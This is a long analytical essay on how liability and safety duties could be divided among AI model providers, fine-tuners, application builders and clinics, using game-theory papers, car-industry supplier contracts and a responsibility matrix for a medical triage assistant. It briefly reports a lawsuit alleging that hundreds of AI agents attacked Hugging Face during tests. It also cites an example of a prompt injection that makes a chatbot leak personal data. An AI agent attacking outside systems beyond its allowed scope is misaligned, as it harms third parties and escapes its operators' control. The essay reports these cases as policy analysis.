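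Google's alleged role was also unusually large. In 2024 it licensed Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. A provider that sells API access to the clinic's builder on standard terms looks more like the seat maker. But if the provider's engineers helped design the step that sorts urgent messages, a claim of substantial participation would be much stronger.

Claims against companies closer to the user have also succeeded, or at least been allowed to proceed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Californian court allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. In the clinic example's terms, Air Canada was a deployer and Workday was an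 application builder.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the site for roughly two and a half days during the company's tests in July, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

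The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

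An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case is still pending.

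OpenAI was running its own agents, so the case involves no application builder or deployer. A judgment could clarify what precautions a developer owes outsiders during its tests, but it would not settle how a model provider and a builder should share the cost when a product harms someone.

### Whether liability should follow control

Companies could share the cost by each paying for the risks they control. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, similarly argue that responsibility under regulation should depend on how much each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would be responsible for their part.

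The same reasoning applies to liability. A company that has to pay for harm it can prevent has a reason to prevent it. If it cannot prevent the harm, it can only raise its prices, buy insurance or leave the market. The judge in Garcia applied a related rule from Florida law, under which a defendant owes a duty of care only if it is in a position to control the risk.

However, an injured person rarely knows who controlled what. If the clinic's patient had to prove whether the model or the system prompt caused the mistake before collecting, she might never be paid. Joint liability lets her collect first and leaves the companies to argue about control afterwards. Caps and indemnities can then undo much of the benefit, because the company with the most control over the fault may end up paying the least.

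Control is hardest to apply as a test for liability when the model and the application are each sound but fail together. For example, an update might improve the model but change its output from "URGENT" to "This sounds urgent", so that the builder's software no longer alerts the nurse.

The patient would have a good claim against the builder under the EU directive, because the assistant as a whole is unsafe. Her claim against the provider would be weaker, because it requires a defective component and the new model is better than the old one. She could argue the provider should have foreseen that customers' software might depend on the wording, but the provider would reply that the fault was in the assistant's design. American rules would probably protect the provider too, since the model is not defective and selling API access is unlikely to count as substantial participation.

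Yet both companies could have prevented the failure. The provider could have warned its customers or kept the old version available. The builder could have made its software alert the nurse whenever it did not recognise the start of an answer. A fair split of liability would depend on how the companies handled the change. The builder should pay if the provider gave proper notice and the builder did not test the new version, but the provider should bear a large share if it changed the model without notice. Under standard terms that promise little notice, however, the builder would struggle to show that the provider had broken any duty.

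When neither company could reasonably have expected the combination to fail, the builder could try to prove that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence is difficult because the builder's own knowledge does not matter, and tests of the complete assistant would probably have revealed most such defects. Member states can also exclude the defence for certain kinds of products.

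So this risk would usually fall on the builder, which is reasonable because the builder chose to combine the parts and was best placed to test them together. The builder also needs to be able to insure against the risk. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability (liability without fault) for companies that deploy AI agents could discourage the use of agents if those companies cannot practically manage or insure the risk. A small builder could have the same problem if insurers are reluctant to cover a medical product whose model can change without notice.

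## Whether a duty on one company makes another do less

If the law makes the application builder responsible for the whole assistant, the model provider may leave the safety work to the builder. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to study this possibility in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a weak safety standard for the builder alone can leave the finished product less safe than no standard at all.

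### How the model works

The paper's model has two companies. The "generalist" is a model provider. The "domain specialist" adapts the provider's model for one field, so it could be a fine-tuner or an application builder. They act in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one company or both.
2. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety and performance of its model.
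3. The builder sees the result, decides how much to add, and sells the product.
4. The companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Safer and better-performing products bring in more revenue. Each company pays for its own investment, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. Either company can drop out, and then both earn nothing.

In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues also analysed a simpler game about safety alone. If the provider brings the model to safety level β₀ and the builder raises it to β₁, their profits are:

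- Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine the cost of the safety work. The provider benefits from all the safety in the finished product but pays only for its own safety work.

Without a rule, the builder adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so if the provider does less, the product is less safe and brings in less revenue. A rule that sets a minimum safety level for the finished product requires the builder to make up any shortfall. The provider can then cut its own work, and the builder does just enough to comply. If the minimum is lower than the level the companies would have reached without the rule, the product ends up less safe, which Laufer and colleagues call "backfiring".

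They prove that in every game of this kind where both companies would invest in safety and performance without a standard, some weak standard backfires. The proof does not cover cases where safety work makes performance much more expensive. A standard above the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire, because the builder has to meet it.

The companies may not be able to avoid the problem by negotiating a better split of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues tested this in 49,686 simulated games, using three common methods for choosing the split, and some weak standards backfired under all three.

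Requiring a suitable minimum investment in safety from each company can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. Each company would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same. A promise alone is not enough, because once the provider has invested, the builder earns more by investing less than it agreed to. The provider expects this and invests less too. Binding minimums let each company invest without worrying that the other will fall short.

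### An example with numbers

This simplified example is not the paper's model. The provider chooses its effort x, and then the builder chooses its effort y. The product's safety is x + y. The provider gains 8 for each unit of safety and spends x² on its effort. The builder earns 30 from the product, plus 4 for each unit of safety, and spends y² on its effort.

With no rule, the builder stops at y = 2, where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. The same calculation gives x = 4 for the provider. The table shows what happens under different rules:

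| Rule | Provider's effort | Builder's effort | Safety | Provider earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 50 |
| Product must reach 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Product must reach 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 56 | 9 |
| Product must reach 5, and the provider must do at least 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 50 |
| Product must reach 8, and the provider must do at least 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 39 | 53 |

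The rule in the second row lowers the product's safety level from 6 to 5. Under the rule, the provider knows that the builder will reach 5 by itself. The provider earns 40 by doing nothing and 32 by choosing 4, so it does nothing.

A floor of 7 raises safety, but the builder does all the safety work and keeps only 9. With a floor above about 7.8, the builder would lose money working alone, so the provider would have to do just enough of the work to keep it in business.

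Combining the floor of 5 with a minimum of 4 for the provider restores the original result, but a much lower minimum would not. If the provider had to do only 1, it would do exactly 1 and earn 39, and safety would stay at 5. In the last row, both companies do more than they would have chosen to and earn more than they did without a rule.

Any floor between 4 and 6 lowers safety in this example. Below 4, the provider would lose more in revenue than it saved. If the provider gained 4 per unit and the builder 8, only floors between 5 and 6 would lower safety. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in the simpler game, where a wider range of standards lowered safety when the provider received more of the revenue.

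### The assumptions behind the result

The standard in the model applies to the finished product, no matter who did the work. Suppose the rule instead required the builder to put in three units of its own effort. The provider could not shift any of its work to the builder, so it would still put in four units, and safety would rise to seven. This suggests that a rule requiring the clinic's builder to run certain tests is less likely to backfire than one that only sets a maximum error rate.

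Another assumption in the model is that the builder can replace whatever the provider leaves out. The builder of the clinic's assistant can add a rule that sends messages about chest pain to a nurse, but it cannot retrain the provider's AI model. If the builder could add at most three units, the provider would have to supply two to reach the floor of 5. The provider would then earn 36, still more than 32, so safety would still fall. But if the builder could add no more than its original two units, the provider would earn only 31 by doing the minimum, so it would keep its effort at 4. Tasks that only the provider can do therefore protect against a fall in safety, provided the product cannot meet the standard without them.

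The mathematical results also cover only one builder, while a general-purpose model has many customers. Suppose the provider's gain of 8 came equally from three builders, and only one of them had to reach 5. The provider would still do best to keep its effort at 4, because cutting its effort would make the other two products less safe and reduce their revenue. A provider is therefore unlikely to neglect its general safety training because of a rule for medical software. But it might well skip tests on chest symptoms, which matter mainly to the customers covered by the rule.

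AI companies do not usually share revenue as they do in the model, either. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes providers that charge for the amount of data used in fine-tuning and then for the text that goes into and out of the AI model. Such a provider gains from a safer assistant only if safety leads to more use. Otherwise, it has little reason to invest in the assistant's safety with or without a rule, so a weak standard could not reduce its effort by much.

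### A model in which weak standards do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result by modelling one provider and several competing builders. One of its examples is a group of travel agencies that use chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency is willing to pay for a safer model or do further training itself.

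The provider invests first, as in the other paper, but the companies negotiate its fee only afterward. The builders then decide how much safety work to add. In this model, a weak standard for builders has no effect, and a stricter one never makes the provider invest less.

The two cases differ mainly because builders behave differently without a rule. In Tsoy's model, each builder aims for a certain level of safety because accidents are expensive, and if the provider does less, the builder makes up the shortfall. The provider can already count on this, so a standard below the builders' own target gives it no new reason to cut back. In the earlier example, by contrast, the builder adds two units whatever the provider does, until the law forces it to add more.

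How the fee is set also affects how much the provider gains by doing less. When the provider in the example stops working on safety, the builder's safety costs rise from 4 to 25. If the two had not yet agreed on a fee, the builder could use this increase to argue for a lower one, and the provider would lose some of what it had saved. The builder can't do this when the fee is a fixed share of revenue.

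So it matters a lot whether a real builder tests until it meets a target or does a fixed amount of testing. If the clinic's builder tests its assistant until it misses fewer than one urgent message in 100, the builder will do more work when the provider supplies a worse model, but if the builder always spends two weeks on testing before a release, it probably won't.

Tsoy finds that the provider may do too little even when a duty doesn't backfire. The provider's safety work benefits every builder, but the provider gets back only part of that benefit in fees. The builders might together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately. Usage-based fees, which Qian and colleagues describe as the normal arrangement, also lead the provider to invest less than a fixed subscription would. A minimum safety requirement can raise the provider's effort, though a very strict one could drive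 it out of the market.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that builders are alike and regulators enforce the rules perfectly. It also assumes that only builders pay for accidents, but an extension in which the provider is liable gives similar results.

### Reputation and liability

A provider that cares about its reputation has another reason not to neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could damage users' trust, and that this may encourage more investment in safety than short-term competition would suggest.

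However, the effect of reputation depends on what the provider gets credit for. Suppose concern for its reputation raised the provider's gain in the example from 8 to 12 per unit of safety. With no rule, it would choose an effort of 6, and safety would be 8. With a floor of 6, it would still do nothing, because it would get credit for a reasonably safe product whoever did the work, and safety would drop to 6.

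A cost that depends on the provider's own effort works better. In the original example with a floor of 5, suppose the provider lost 3 for every unit its effort fell below 4, perhaps because journalists or courts traced faults to its model. It could then earn only about 30 by cutting back, so it would stay at 4.

Such tracing is difficult for the clinic's assistant. The patient with the tight chest knows the clinic's name and perhaps the builder's, but probably not the provider's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A heart attack six weeks after a badly chosen appointment would be both delayed and hard to trace.

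Liability could give the provider a more direct reason to do its part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an old principle from the economics of accident law: when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to do too little. The EU's new product liability rules partly follow this principle, though an indemnity from the builder can weaken their effect on the provider.

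### Carmakers' demands for evidence

Under Regulation 155, only the vehicle manufacturer answers to the authority, which is the structure Laufer and colleagues warn about. A supplier could neglect security and leave the manufacturer to find the flaws. But carmakers can protect themselves by settling the supplier's tasks before it starts work, which the builder in the model cannot do.

In the example, the builder could refuse to buy unless the provider put in an effort of 4. The provider would accept, because it would earn 32 instead of nothing. A car manufacturer does much the same when its interface agreement requires a supplier to test an infotainment unit. The capability check, the test reports and visits to the supplier help the manufacturer find out whether the supplier did the work.

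This should work best for custom parts. A maker of generic chips such as NXP has usually finished its design before the customer makes any demands, so the supplier moves first, as in the model. The same is true of most AI models. A builder can still threaten not to buy a model without evidence of medical testing, but the threat is only credible if the builder has another option, and small builders rarely have the bargaining power to get such evidence.

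The Ponemon Institute's 2018 survey found that many companies in the car industry did not use this defence, and that product security teams were less common at suppliers than at manufacturers. This would fit with suppliers leaving security to their customers, but suppliers may also have been smaller or had less money.

The survey did not measure whether suppliers did more work when customers asked for evidence. To find out, researchers would need to compare a supplier's testing for customers who demand reports with its testing for customers who don't. They would also need to look at the tests themselves, since a supplier could respond by writing longer reports about the same tests.

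### Evidence from AI companies

Both papers are theoretical and contain no data on what providers do. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It based its concern about underinvestment on economic theory and studies of other industries. The 2026 report found only limited evidence on how well AI developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

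Laufer similarly cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law. He compares a rule that covers only companies building on AI models to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He recommends holding both these companies and the model makers accountable.

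Current AI laws, including the EU AI Act, place some duties on providers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on the most powerful models, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

But a provider can have many duties, none of which sets a minimum for the risk in question. The EU's documentation rules do not require a model to recognise heart symptoms, and the American laws focus on catastrophes. For the clinic's assistant, these laws may be closer to the example's provider minimum of 1 than to its minimum of 4. If the EU set a weak standard for medical assistants, the provider could meet all its own duties and still leave the medical testing to the builder.

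The EU's high-risk rules could provide a test when they start to apply in December 2027. Researchers could record how much testing providers do before and after that date for emergency triage, which the rules cover, and for a use they don't cover, such as restaurant bookings. If testing fell only for triage, that would support the theory. Providers might cut back before the deadline, so researchers would need to start collecting data well before then.

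## Testing the comparison, with a division of duties for one application

A company that builds on someone else's AI model would benefit from what a carmaker gets from its suppliers: agreed tasks, test reports and warnings about faults. The argument for copying the carmakers' arrangement has five premises:

1. One company assembles the whole product and can answer for it.
2. The companies can list and assign the tasks before work starts.
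3. The customer can get evidence from the supplier.
4. The component stays stable enough for that evidence to hold.
5. The arrangement has made cars more secure.

In a 2023 paper on regulating large generative models, the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer likened AI supply chains to those of manufacturers, according to Reed and colleagues. In both, several companies may adapt a product one after another or at the same time. But even if the supply chains are similar, the companies may not be able to divide the work in the same way.

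### One company that can answer for the product

This premise mostly holds for the clinic's assistant. The application builder chose the model, wrote the system prompt and connected the calendar, so it can test everything together.

It knows much less about the model itself. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, criticised the EU's original AI Act proposal for treating AI providers like manufacturers of "dishwashers or toys". A dishwasher's maker knows best how to make it safe, but an AI system keeps changing after it leaves its developer, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in a summary of the argument.

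According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models because of ChatGPT and similar products. This partly addresses the criticism, since model providers now have their own duties. But CERRE finds that AI supply chains remain more complex and changeable than the Act assumes.

Suppose the clinic connects its assistant to another company's triage program, and the two start exchanging messages. The clinic assembled this combination, though it may not employ any software engineers, and the companies that built the two programs may not know about it.

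Naming one company as the owner of the whole system does not give it more control. Blycha and colleagues point out that recording a downstream company as the owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers have sometimes shifted the work of managing risk onto their users, which can make risk management less effective.

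An alternative is to divide the system into parts and make one company accountable for each. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, does this with five layers. In one of its examples, an attacker slips instructions to a customer-service chatbot and gets it to reveal personal data:

- The model provider answers for how easily such instructions fool the model, and for documenting the weakness.
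- The cloud company answers for keeping its customers' systems separate.
- The application developer answers for the filters, and for limiting the data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that uses the chatbot answers for deciding which data it may use, and for having a plan for incidents.

Someone also has to be responsible for how the parts work together. This should be the builder for a finished product, or the clinic if it connects two finished products without asking their builders.

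### Listing the tasks before work starts

A builder could start from an existing list of tasks, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), and delete what does not apply. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, with separate guidelines for five roles, including model providers, application providers and customers.

Timing is more of a problem, because the provider has usually finished the model before the builder becomes a customer. The provider could publish one division of tasks for all its customers, as Eclipse S-CORE does for its car software. The builder, the fine-tuner and the clinic could then divide the remaining tasks among themselves before they start work.

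It is also hard to tell when some of these tasks are finished, because a model learns its behaviour from data. A carmaker can require a phone program to reject oversized photographs, and an engineer can point to the lines of code that do it. The clinic's builder can write "alert a nurse about any chest symptom" in the system prompt, but the model may not always follow that instruction.

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on such instructions and finds contradictory claims about what they achieve. Some studies report that explicit instructions make unsafe answers less common. Others suggest that models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that users define. Neumann and colleagues warn that relying on instructions can create a false sense of control.

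So the matrix should define such a task by a test result. "The assistant misses fewer than one urgent message in 100 on the agreed test" is better than "the builder writes a rule for urgent messages". The companies could set the limit using a standard that Reed and colleagues suggest for regulators: an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. The clinic could give the same messages to its receptionists and count how many urgent ones they miss.

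Learned behaviour also makes mistakes harder to trace. PCAutomotive could show that Volkswagen's phone program had set aside too little memory. When the assistant misses a message about chest pain, the cause could be the model, the fine-tuning or the system prompt. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that different inputs can lead to the same output, so the output may not reveal its source. The companies should therefore agree in advance who will lead an investigation, regardless of who is at fault.

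### Getting evidence from the supplier

Providers already produce many of the kinds of evidence a builder needs. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider is a model card, documents about the training data, bias tests, red-team results and a list of software components. The Cloud Security Alliance has a questionnaire for customers to evaluate suppliers. But neither organization can make a provider answer, and CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to laws and contracts.

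The comparison with cars is weakest here because a small builder has little bargaining power. Even the US government's contract with OpenAI includes no right to safety test results. Cen and colleagues note that companies controlling scarce resources at the top of the supply chain can set prices and indirectly control risks further down. Reed and colleagues add that a customer can ask for information only if it knows what it needs.

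The law could require providers to supply the evidence. Article 53 of the AI Act already makes them document their models for builders, but its list of minimum contents does not mention test results. Lawmakers could add test results for a few broad uses, such as medicine, to that list and require providers to report serious faults.

A regulator could also work through the customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to make sure that certain suppliers do three things:

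- disclose any development that could seriously affect their service
- cooperate with the regulator
- give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to the data and premises they need

Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. A health regulator could try the same with clinics, and model providers might respond with standard medical terms that even a small builder could get. But banks are valuable customers, and a provider might prefer to give up medical sales rather than offer such terms.

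The UK also has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. These suppliers must submit annual self-assessments, run scenario tests and take part in incident exercises. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. They warn that a foreign provider's government might object, and that providers could face overlapping rules from many countries.

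The rule should specify which medical tests a provider must run, as well as what it must disclose. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring can create evidence against the company that does it, which gives companies a reason to prefer ignorance. If a provider only had to share the tests it had run, it could comply by running none.

### Keeping the evidence current

The software in a car part can also change after delivery. But the maker of an infotainment unit has to send updates through the carmaker, whereas an AI provider can replace the model behind thousands of products in a day. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw in one such update could spread to many products, especially if the companies communicate poorly.

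Changes to the provider's system-level instructions can have the same effect. Neumann and colleagues note that providers can revise these instructions at short notice, often as a quick fix for a problem, and that most keep them confidential. The clinic's builder may therefore see the assistant behave differently even though the model's version number has not changed.

Dated versions would help if the provider promised to keep the model and the provider's own instructions fixed in each version. Testers would then record the version in every report and test again after any change. But providers retire old versions, so a builder may have to repeat its tests at least once a year, while a carmaker may use the same part for the whole production run.

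The tests also have to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the old version misses 2% of urgent messages and the new one 3%. With separate sets of messages, the builder would need about 3,800 urgent messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same messages could reduce that number. Once the builder has written the messages, it can reuse them for every update.

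If the new version fails, the builder needs an alternative. Volkswagen Group buys its MIB3 units from several suppliers, but Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains generally lack this kind of backup. They add that an application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another. A builder of medical products could keep a second model tested and ready, though this would nearly double its testing.

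### Whether the arrangement has made cars more secure

Nobody has shown that interface agreements reduce vulnerabilities in cars. Studies of the agreements do not measure this, and in the PerfektBlue case one carmaker never received the warning through its supply chain.

This weakens the argument for copying the arrangement in full, though it does not prove that the contracts are useless. AI companies can adopt the parts with an obvious purpose, such as naming who will send a warning, but they should not assume that a completed matrix makes a product safer.

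Model providers are also better placed than carmakers to find out whether sharing more information helps builders find faults. Suppose 200 builders of medical products want more information from a model provider. The provider could give a random half of them detailed test results and early notice of updates, and give the other half the same information a year later. Researchers could compare how many faults each half found before release. The provider would still have to warn all 200 about anything dangerous.

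### One model with very many customers

A fault in a widely used model can affect far more products at once than a fault in a car part. Reed and colleagues describe a further risk in finance, where AI agents built on similar models may make the same decisions even though the firms have not agreed to do so. In the same way, two hundred clinics could all underestimate the same symptom.

Having so many customers can also make a provider's safety work cheaper per customer. If a medical test costs $500,000 and serves 1,000 builders, the cost is $500 per builder. A carmaker's supplier can rarely spread the cost of a test so widely. These savings are a good reason to give the provider any task whose result many customers can use.

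Another difference is that some dangers, such as help with a weapon, come from the model alone, whereas an infotainment unit cannot crash a car unless it is installed in one. Contracts between companies do little about these dangers, because the people at risk are not the companies' customers. Public law has to impose the duty to test for such dangers.

### A responsibility matrix for the clinic's assistant

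The matrix below is an illustration, not a template for a real contract. It covers a case in which the model provider runs the models on its own computers, a fine-tuner made the medical version, and the builder sells the assistant to many clinics. Each task has one company that answers for it, even if others do some of the work. "Contested" marks the entries that a company could reasonably dispute.

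| Task | Who answers for it | What the others do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model for dangerous capabilities | Model provider | Outside evaluators run some of the tests | The danger exists whoever uses the model |
| Test the original model on medical questions | Model provider (contested) | Fine-tuner and builder suggest cases | One set of tests can serve all medical customers |
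| Retest after fine-tuning | Fine-tuner (contested) | Provider supplies its safety tests and earlier scores | The fine-tuner made the change |
| Test the finished assistant | Builder | Clinics supply realistic messages | Only the builder has all the parts |
| Review the assistant's choices | Clinic (contested) | Builder provides a review screen | The clinic employs the nurses |
| Keep logs and track missed urgent messages | Builder | Clinics check samples, and the others record their model versions | The builder can combine figures from many clinics |
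| Give notice of model changes | Model provider (contested) | Fine-tuner updates its version, and builder retests the assistant | The provider knows about the change first |
| Report a missed urgent message | Clinic | Builder tells the fine-tuner and provider, without the patient's name | The clinic usually hears about it first |
| Investigate, and protect patients meanwhile | Builder | The others supply records and repeat tests | The builder can change the assistant quickly, whatever the cause |
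| Warn other customers about a fault in the model | Model provider (contested) | Customers pass the warning on | The provider has the longest list of customers |
| Repair the medical model | Fine-tuner (contested) | Provider corrects the original if the fault is there | The fine-tuner has the medical data and made this version |

Some rows need a second signature. Butt and colleagues distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to accept it, which may fall on different companies. For example, the fine-tuner produces its retest results, and the builder has to read them and decide whether they are good enough. Without a named person to accept the results, they could go unread.

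### The contested entries

A model provider could object to the medical tests because medicine is only one of hundreds of uses of its model. But the game theory of Laufer and colleagues suggests that the provider may do less itself if only the builder has to test. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could test a few broad medical skills, such as recognising an emergency, and the builder could test everything specific to its product.

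CoSAI's table divides fine-tuning differently, making the model provider accountable for it and the application developer responsible for doing it. However, CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes companies that adapt models for a particular field, so the clinic's fine-tuner might count as one. The entry here assigns the duty to whoever made the change, but a fine-tuner with only API access cannot inspect the model and will need the provider's help.

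Responsibility for reviewing the assistant's choices is harder to assign. CoSAI adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to AI agents. At the lowest levels, where a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent is responsible for what it does. Once the agent carries out plans that a person has approved, or works under supervision, the application developer is responsible for its behaviour. Under this scheme, the developer would be responsible for a bad offer even if a nurse had approved it.

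Under the matrix, the builder is responsible for how often the assistant is wrong, and the clinic for having a nurse available to review the assistant's choices. If the builder's screen buries urgent messages among routine ones, the clinic can fairly say it never had a proper chance to catch the mistake.

Providers already give some notice of changes, but they may resist a duty to report every one. The contract could limit the duty to new versions, changes to the provider's own instructions, and any drop in scores on the agreed medical tests.

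A provider might not want to warn all its customers about a fault that it has confirmed in only one product, because it could damage its reputation or raise a false alarm. The contract could set a threshold for these warnings, such as two builders reporting the same mistake or the provider reproducing it in its own tests.

The fine-tuner and the builder may also disagree about whether anything needs repair. They can avoid most of this argument by agreeing on an acceptable error rate before the first test.

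### The matrix for an open-weight model

If the fine-tuner starts from a model that it has downloaded, and the builder runs the medical version on its own or rented computers, several entries change:

| Task | What changes |
|---|---|
| Test the original model for dangerous capabilities | The provider still answers for it, but must also test what happens when someone trains the safeguards away, because it cannot recall the model |
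| Test the original model on medical questions | The provider publishes its results with the weights. If it has none, the fine-tuner runs the tests |
| Retest after fine-tuning | The fine-tuner still answers for it, and can now examine both models directly |
| Keep logs and track missed urgent messages | The builder has the only full record of the model's answers |
| Give notice of model changes | The builder answers for it, because the model changes only when the builder installs a new version |
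| Warn other customers about a fault in the model | The provider has to warn the public, because it does not know who has the model |
| Repair the medical model | The fine-tuner can attempt a repair without the provider, but every builder then has to install it |

The other entries stay the same, because they depend on the assistant, the nurses and the patients. The builder also takes over the guardrails and the monitoring for misuse, which CoSAI lists among the customer's tasks when the customer runs a model itself.

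The stable weights are an advantage because the builder can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes, and no provider can change it. But any fault in that version also remains.

Getting evidence from the provider is harder. Butt and colleagues consider a supplier that "ships weights and operates nothing" and conclude that its evidence can reach the other companies only through contracts. Their software reports such a case as unclear ownership instead of assigning the duty to whoever runs the model. For a free download, the only contract may be a licence in which the provider promises nothing.

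A public duty would therefore be most useful for open-weight models, but Article 53 exempts many of them from the documentation that builders would otherwise receive. If no provider has to supply evidence, the fine-tuner should treat the model like a volunteer-maintained image library and run the missing tests itself before selling anything to the builder.
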